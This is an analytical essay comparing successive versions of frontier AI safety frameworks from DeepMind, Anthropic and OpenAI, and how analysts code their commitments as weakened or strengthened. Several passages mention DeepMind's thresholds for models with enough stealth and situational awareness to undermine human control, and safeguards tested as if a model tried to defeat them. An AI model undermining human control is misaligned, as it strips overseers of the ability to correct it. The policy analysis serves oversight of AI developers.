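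The change to safety cases is the clearest of the five. In version 2.0, DeepMind wrote that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The commitment drops two rungs on Zhu's ladder, and an update now depends on evidence that emerges after release. Stelling and colleagues quoted the weaker sentence but still gave DeepMind 50% for this kind of monitoring and judged it the most explicit of the twelve companies on the practice.

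The case of the councils is less clear. Version 2.0 assigned the review of response plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils, joined by "and/or". Under Zhu's own rule, names after "such as" are illustrations, and deleting them is not a material change. Version 2.0 also did not name the bodies that approved safety cases. A better reason for the label is that DeepMind deleted a promise that its AGI Safety Council would "periodically review the implementation of the Framework". Version 3.0 provides for a review of DeepMind's adherence at least once a year but no longer names the reviewer.

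The list of monitoring sources raises the same problem, because the word "like" introduced only examples. A nearby change is again a clearer loss, because DeepMind had written that it should review its safeguards periodically, but version 3.0 mentions only updating them if monitoring shows a need.

### Rivals' models as a reason to deploy

Under version 3.0, DeepMind can consider what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when judging whether its own safeguards are good enough. DeepMind reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Stelling and colleagues use quotation marks for a blunter phrase about justifying deployment decisions, but that phrase doesn't appear in version 3.0.

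They also write that version 2.0 had no such provision. That is correct for deployment safeguards, but Google DeepMind already allowed itself to adjust the recommended security levels in light of other companies' models. Version 3.0 changed the condition for doing so:

- In version 2.0, DeepMind might lower the level if its model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".
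- In version 3.0, it might do so if comparable public models "have weaker security applied".

The old condition relied on some evidence that comparable models were harmless, while the new one requires only that other developers protect their comparable models less well. SaferAI's table omits this change, though it may matter as much as the new deployment provision. OpenAI promises to announce when it relies on its marginal-risk clause, but DeepMind makes no such promise for either provision.

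### Whether losing "2x" weakened the research threshold

DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research has had three wordings:

| Version | When a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | It "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| 2.0 | It "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, so that progress is "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" |
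| 3.0 and 3.1 | It "has been used" to accelerate AI development, so that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

In the post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that warrant "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". SiliconANGLE (2025) passed on the explanation that the refinements separate routine concerns from the most consequential threats.

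Zhu codes the loss of the number as partly announced, which seems right. By "sharpened", DeepMind probably meant that it had concentrated the thresholds on severe harm, not that it had made them more exact. A careful reader might have guessed that some thresholds had become narrower, but not that one had lost its only number.

The argument for calling the change a weakening is that the new wording is harder for outsiders to check. If progress doubled, critics could point to "2x" and ask why DeepMind hadn't declared the threshold crossed. That challenge is much harder to make when the wording is "substantially". The fixed baseline also mattered, because the measured increase depends on the comparison period. Suppose the pace of progress was 1 in 2020–2024 and AI later raised it to 2. Measured against the old baseline, it has doubled. If DeepMind instead used a longer history that included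 the faster years and averaged 1.5, the increase would be only a third.

However, "2x" was only an example. A company whose progress had sped up 1.8-fold could have used it to argue that the threshold was still some way off. Without the number, it would have to explain why an 80% acceleration isn't substantial. A number can also create false precision when nobody has a good measure of AI progress.

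DeepMind's own history shows that even a change between two numbers can be hard to label. Going from 3x to 2x looks like a stricter threshold, but the first figure referred to algorithms and the second to AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's estimates of annual gains allow a rough comparison: 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. If only the algorithmic part advances three times as fast, the overall pace rises by this factor:

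log(4.2 × 2.8³ × 3) ÷ log(4.2 × 2.8 × 3) ≈ 1.6

If improvements after training also count as algorithmic progress, the factor is about 2.2. The new example could therefore have been harder or easier to reach than the old one.

The other thresholds in version 3.0 follow the same pattern. DeepMind replaced a cybersecurity test based on cutting attackers' costs at least tenfold with one based on "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model that cut costs fivefold could now cross the threshold if the harm were severe enough, while one that cut them tenfold might not. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the new text is vaguer about the harm but covers help to "low to medium resourced actors" instead of only low-resourced ones. SaferAI's table includes the loss of precision but not the wider range of actors.

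Removing a number from a threshold makes it harder to enforce from outside, but doesn't by itself mean that safeguards will apply later. The research threshold still deserves the label "weakened", mainly because DeepMind deleted the words "can or", which covered a model that is able to accelerate progress but hasn't yet done so. Neither analysis emphasises this deletion. The alert thresholds may still give DeepMind some warning, but the research threshold itself is now met only after the acceleration has happened.

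### What grew stronger in version 3.0

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory, but it recommends a security level for it and applies the same safety-case procedure that it uses for other kinds of misuse.

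The more demanding addition concerns models that speed up AI research. DeepMind now requires a safety case before large-scale internal use of such a model, as well as before external release. Flynn and colleagues explained that these models could act in undirected ways and that developers would probably build them into their own work.

Three further gains received less attention:

- All external deployments of a model that has crossed a misuse threshold now need an approved safety case. Version 2.0 required one only for general release.
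- DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment, where it had previously only "intended" to test its most powerful models regularly.
- DeepMind no longer writes that its adoption of the protocols may depend on what other companies do.

Version 3.0 strengthened some parts of DeepMind's broader approach to misalignment and weakened others. The post correctly presents the internal safety cases as an expansion of that approach. But DeepMind also relabelled the older section on models that might undermine human control as "illustrative only". It changed its description of automated monitoring of a model's reasoning from "an effective mitigation" to "one possible mitigation", and removed a passage recommending that developers test their safeguards as if the model were trying to defeat them.

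### Version 3.1 and its six quiet weakenings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is the main exception to the pattern in Zhu's data. Only 38% of its material changes to existing commitments weakened them, and its changelog had the lowest strict silent rate of the eight narrative and itemised accounts that Zhu compared.

The largest addition is the Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical thresholds and cover "significant" rather than "severe" harm. DeepMind added a paragraph to its September 2025 post saying the new levels would help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other replaces the illustrative misalignment section and applies when a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly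 undermining human control. DeepMind promises to assess such a model periodically and to add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

DeepMind also raised the recommended security for its misuse thresholds to a new "Security Level 2+". The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. A year earlier, Anthropic had scaled back its own standard for protection against insiders.

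*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, calls the update "a meaningful improvement", mainly because of the tracked levels and the higher security standard. Its criticisms concern vagueness. DeepMind doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level. The new governance section, which the changelog lists as an improvement, leaves out who can block a deployment and doesn't restore the council names that DeepMind had removed seven months earlier.

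The post doesn't discuss any weakened commitments. Zhu found six, and DeepMind fully announced none of them, although it fully announced eight of the ten strengthened ones. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the changes were independent, but they may not be, because one changelog covers them all. Each of its six entries begins with a word like "introduced", "outlined" or "included", which makes it hard to report a loosened commitment.

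Zhu found only three changes of any kind that the changelog didn't point to at all, so at least three of the six weakenings must have been partly announced. The paper doesn't discuss the six individually. A comparison of the two texts suggests some candidates, which may not match Zhu's:

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly duty | DeepMind will update the framework at least once a year | DeepMind will review it at least once a year |
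| Small external releases | A new model's first external deployment requires an assessment | DeepMind may skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases if an internal body accepts the risk |
| Internal use of research models | Safety case for large-scale use | Safety case for high-risk use |
| New versions of a model | Reassessment after meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Reassessment only if DeepMind also believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk |

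The first change loses little, since a yearly review is more sensible than a yearly edit made to meet a deadline. The third could be an improvement, because a small internal project can be dangerous. Google DeepMind's examples of high-risk use include automating AI research and building security infrastructure. But some large-scale uses may no longer qualify, and under Zhu's rules a change that both widens and narrows a commitment counts as a weakening.

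The change in the last row matters most in practice. In February 2026, The Midas Project relied on the older wording when it asked whether Google had evaluated its updated Deep Think mode. Two months later, DeepMind added a condition that depends on its own belief about the risk. The closest changelog entry is "Included more detail on our risk management process". There is no public evidence that the dispute prompted the change, and version 3.0 already let DeepMind skip steps if an earlier assessment was "still appropriate". But a critic could have tested the old trigger against benchmark scores, whereas under the new one a large jump in performance is no longer enough to establish that DeepMind must do a new assessment.

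## Why analysts label the same change differently

Analysts who compare two versions of a framework seldom disagree about which words changed, but they label the changes differently because they measure the new wording against different baselines and add up the changes in different ways. Depending on these choices, an analyst using only Zhu's coding sheet could report that anywhere from 37% to 75% of changes were weakenings.

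### The promise or the practice

OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations in its Beta framework, then made outside testing optional in version 2. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the new text "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had ignored the old promise. Zhu compares only published texts, so a commitment counts the same whether or not the company kept it.

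The case for judging by practice is that deleting a promise the company wasn't keeping makes nobody less safe and corrects a false impression. But a promise can be useful before a company keeps it, because critics can hold the company to it. Since January 2026, Californian law has also required large developers to follow their published frameworks. If OpenAI had left the audit promise in place, it would presumably have had to start keeping it, or remove it and publish a justification. The unkept promise was therefore more valuable than it seemed, though this isn't evidence of OpenAI's motives, since the law didn't exist when it rewrote the framework.

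Williams and Freund also compare revisions with what they expected the company to do, a different baseline from the text or past conduct. They worried less than others about the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. This baseline is sensible for estimating how much danger a revision adds, but odd for labelling revisions, because an analyst who expected nothing from any company would never call a revision a weakening.

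### Whether vagueness weakens a promise

Zhu codes DeepMind's removal of "2x" from its AI research threshold as a weakening, although precision is not among the six kinds of change the codebook treats as material. The precision criterion comes from the examples used to calibrate the coding, which include a threshold that lost its number and a list of monitoring sources that became a general phrase.

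The "2x" example is also an awkward case for Zhu's rule that items after "e.g." are only illustrations, because DeepMind had written "e.g. 2x". A coder who applied the rule strictly could call the removal of the number immaterial and still code the threshold as weakened because it lost the words "can or".

Other analysts think a vaguer standard can constrain a company more. Stein-Perlman came to hold this view of Anthropic's 2024 security standard, which replaced a list of measures with a goal and a way to show that the company had met it. SaferAI called the same change a dilution.

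How much a word like "robust" requires depends largely on who decides whether the company has met the standard. A demanding auditor could take it to require more than any list of controls, while a company in a hurry could take it to require very little. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each make that decision themselves, so for now I would count lost precision as a weakening unless the new text adds something an outsider can check, such as which attackers the safeguards must stop.

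### Counting clauses or weighing them

Karnofsky calls the move away from implied pauses the biggest change in RSP 3.0. In Zhu's trace, the promise to pause training is one row. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the 60 existing commitments that it materially changed. If it had left the pause alone, the figures would have been 55 of 59:

56 ÷ 60 = 93.3%

55 ÷ 59 = 93.2%

The change that most people argued about therefore moves the weakening share by about a tenth of a percentage point. SaferAI's rubric gives a policy on halting development 3.25% of the total score, which is more than one row in sixty but still small. Williams and Freund list the pause first among their six changes and first among their reasons for concern.

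Zhu decided against scoring with a rubric like SaferAI's because a rubric measures how good a framework is and misses changes to commitments outside its criteria. The objection is fair, but equal weights are also a judgement about importance, and nobody defends them as a description of risk. The 93% is good evidence that Anthropic loosened its policy throughout, but readers have to look at the clauses to judge how much the loosening matters.

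### What additions do to the total

The weakening share leaves out new commitments. An analyst who thinks gains should offset losses could count every addition as a strengthening:

share with additions = losses ÷ (losses + strengthenings + additions)

Losses here are weakened, removed and relocated commitments. The table applies this formula to Zhu's counts.

| Revision | Losses | Strengthened | Added | Share without additions | Share with additions |
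|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PF 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| Anthropic RSP 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 65% |
| Anthropic RSP 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| DeepMind FSF 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% | 53% |
| DeepMind FSF 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 22% |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| All twelve pairs | 230 | 76 | 173 | 75% | 48% |

(Zhu prints 74% for FSF 3.0, using a total one lower than the counts give.)

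Even on this generous assumption, losses still outnumber gains in both of Anthropic's rewrites and in OpenAI's. The three stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. OpenAI's rewrite and RSP 3.0 are almost level on the first measure but six points apart on the second, because Anthropic added more.

Across all twelve pairs, losses make up slightly less than half of the changes. That result depends on Meta, which added 57 commitments in one revision. Without Meta, losses make up 219 of 398 changes, or 55%.

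Zhu counts every addition as a gain, which favors the companies, but a little less than it might seem, because Zhu doesn't classify every new clause as an addition. For example, Zhu codes the marginal-risk clauses that OpenAI and DeepMind introduced as weakenings of older commitments.

The number of additions also depends on what the coder accepts as a counterpart. A coder who rejected Zhu's match between Anthropic's old trigger for a comprehensive assessment and the new schedule of Risk Reports could list the schedule as an addition. That would give RSP 3.0 27 additions and lower its share with additions from 65% to 64%. A single decision like this has little effect on the results, but a trace contains dozens of them.

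Zhu's 54 mixed changes, such as Meta's replacement of its flat ban on releasing high-risk models, raise a similar problem. Three ways of treating them give these results:

| Treatment of mixed changes | Losses | Changes counted | Weakening share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As weakenings (Zhu's rule) | 230 | 306 | 75% |
| Left out | 177 | 252 | 70% |
| As strengthenings | 177 | 306 | 58% |

If both mixed changes and additions count as gains, 177 of 479 changes, or 37%, loosened commitments. I don't find that figure credible, since this way of counting resolves every doubtful case in the companies' favour. The range from 58% to 75% is more informative, because the companies loosened most of the existing commitments they materially changed, however one treats mixed changes.

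### Promises that were always conditional

Some defenders of RSP 3.0 argue that the revision gave up little, because Anthropic's promises had never been absolute. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones. Williams and Freund likewise write that the pause commitment "has always been conditional".

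"Always" is too strong for version 1.0, in which Anthropic made an exception only for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund are more exact than in their main text in a footnote, where they point out that this exception was narrow and that Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

A conditional promise can become weaker while remaining conditional. Suppose a company might need to stop in ten situations, and its promise to do so has an exception that excuses it in one of them. The promise covers the other nine. If a revision widens the exception to six situations, the promise covers only four. For this reason, broadening such an exception counts as a material change in Zhu's codebook.

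Every company can revise its framework. If that kept a promise from counting as a commitment, no framework would contain any commitments and no revision could weaken one. The ability to revise is a good reason to rely less on all such promises, but it doesn't help analysts tell a revision that loosens a policy from one that doesn't.

### When Anthropic lost its pause commitment

The same choices explain why analysts disagree about when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Zhu codes a silent weakening in version 2.0, published in October 2024. Williams and Freund date the loss to version 3.0, in February 2026. Most press reports do too, including Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* and a report by Firstpost.

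They rely on different sentences:

| What Anthropic wrote | RSP versions | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| It would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when safety procedures fell behind | 1.0 | Zhu, as the promise weakened in 2024; Firstpost, as the promise dropped in 2026 |
| It would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" when safeguards weren't ready | 2.0 to 2.2 | Zhu, as the 2024 replacement |
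| It would "pause training" of models at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place | 2.0 to 2.2 | Zhu, as the promise weakened in 2026 |
| The policy was a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | 2.0 to 2.2 | Williams and Freund, as the promise dropped in 2026 |
| It would delay development while it had a clear lead and no strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained | 3.0 | Zhu, as the 2026 replacement |

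The fourth sentence explains most of the disagreement. Anthropic added it in version 2.0, the same revision that removed the original pause sentence. A reader could therefore say that Anthropic restated its promise in 2024 and kept it until 2026. Zhu's rules probably wouldn't count the new sentence as a commitment, because grammatically it reports what Anthropic had released in September 2023. Williams and Freund, who weren't applying a grammatical rule, read it as most people would, as implying that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable.

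Zhu could also have compared the 2023 sentence with a different one in version 2.0, where Anthropic wrote that it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it couldn't show it had met the ASL-3 safeguards. This looks like a closer match because it also covers both training and release. But Anthropic explains what restricting means in the section that Zhu quotes, which allows interim measures, so under this comparison the 2023 promise would still have become weaker.

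The disagreement with Williams and Freund is smaller than the dates suggest. Zhu records a second weakening of the pause in 2026 and labels this one as announced. One of the codebook's examples also describes version 3.0 as having "removed unilateral pause commitments". Williams and Freund compare only the 2026 pair of versions, so their analysis doesn't cover the 2024 change.

Press accounts mix the versions. Semafor describes the previous policy as a "binary trigger" that stopped training at a threshold unless Anthropic could be certain of safety. That is closer to version 1.0 than to version 2.2, which included interim measures. Under version 1.0, a triggered evaluation meant a pause if the next level's protections weren't ready. PC Gamer quotes what it calls Anthropic's original commitment, in which the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause. So even in 2023, Anthropic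 presented the pause partly as a consequence of its other promises.

Firstpost, citing a statement to Business Insider, reports that Anthropic would no longer abide by its commitment to "pause the scaling". Anthropic had removed those words from the policy sixteen months earlier. If the report is accurate, Anthropic was still treating the 2023 promise as in force, which supports the later date.

Anthropic's documents support both dates. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that its previous policy promised acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That account makes February 2026 the turning point, but it leaves out the footnote about competitors that had been in the policy since 2024. Anthropic's undated statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* supports the earlier date. In it, Anthropic quotes the version 1.0 wording, says it is adopting the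 RSP "unilaterally", and calls the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The version 1.0 wording disappeared about a year later, and Anthropic's changelog didn't mention the change.

Each way of labelling gives its own answer:

| How the analyst labels changes | When Anthropic lost the commitment |
|---|---|
| Traces each sentence | It weakened the commitment in 2024 and again in 2026 |
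| Looks for the general promise | 2026 |
| Judges by conduct | No date, since Anthropic does not appear to have paused under any version |
| Counts vagueness as weakening | 2024, when "acceptable levels" took the place of set procedures |
| Counts clauses equally | One of 47 losses in 2024 and one of 56 in 2026 |
| Weighs clauses by importance | 2026, in Karnofsky's judgement |
| Lets additions offset losses | Arguably never: Anthropic added a duty to withdraw unsafe models in 2024 and Risk Reports in 2026 |
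| Requires a promise that ordinary rivals can't excuse | 2024, when Anthropic broadened the exception |
| Discounts any promise the company can revise | It never had one |

In short, I think Anthropic narrowed the commitment in 2024 and gave it up in 2026. Under version 2.2, it still had to find safeguards as good as the required ones or withdraw the model, unless it openly invoked the footnote about competitors. Under version 3.0, it can proceed without the safeguards it recommends to the industry, except in the two situations where it has promised to delay.

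An analyst who starts with version 2.2 will underestimate how much Anthropic gave up, because the promise had already shrunk by then. Still, saying the promise was "lost in 2024" is too strong, and Zhu doesn't say it.

### Where the analysts stand

Most of the people who label these changes have some stake in the answer. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite, so one would expect him to present it as an improvement. That gives more weight to his admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise. METR helped to invent the kind of policy its catalogue covers, although the catalogue doesn't grade the companies. In version 1.0, Anthropic thanks ARC Evals, as METR was then called, for "substantial advice and collaboration" on its commitments.

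Williams and Freund's post carries a notice that it represents their own views and refers readers to GovAI's approach to conflicts of interest. They also say they largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the change. Anyone can check whether Anthropic deleted the sentence they quote, so these disclosures don't affect that claim. The disclosures are more relevant to their view that Risk Reports and the Roadmap help make up for the loss, which can't be settled by comparing texts.

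Of these analyses, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* starts with the lowest opinion of the company. It calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and accuses it of abandoning promises whenever convenient, but it judges the new framework "clearly better" and welcomes the marginal-risk clause that Zhu counts as a weakening. Distrust seems to have softened the verdict, since an extra exception matters little if the framework was never going to constrain OpenAI. Low expectations had much the same effect on Williams and Freund's view of the pause.

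SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, grades companies by the standards of industries that measure their risks, so it is likely to give a lower grade when a company removes the number from a threshold. The Midas Project campaigns for companies to correct the backtracking it finds, so it has a reason to look first for weakened commitments.

Zhu names no funder in the acknowledgements but has an interest in the result, because a high rate of silent changes is the main evidence for the proposed duty to list every change. Using Anthropic's models as coders could bias the results the other way, toward a lower rate. Zhu has published the passages and the reason for every code, so readers can check, for example, whether "act promptly" really replaced "commit to pause" in the row on the 2024 pause.
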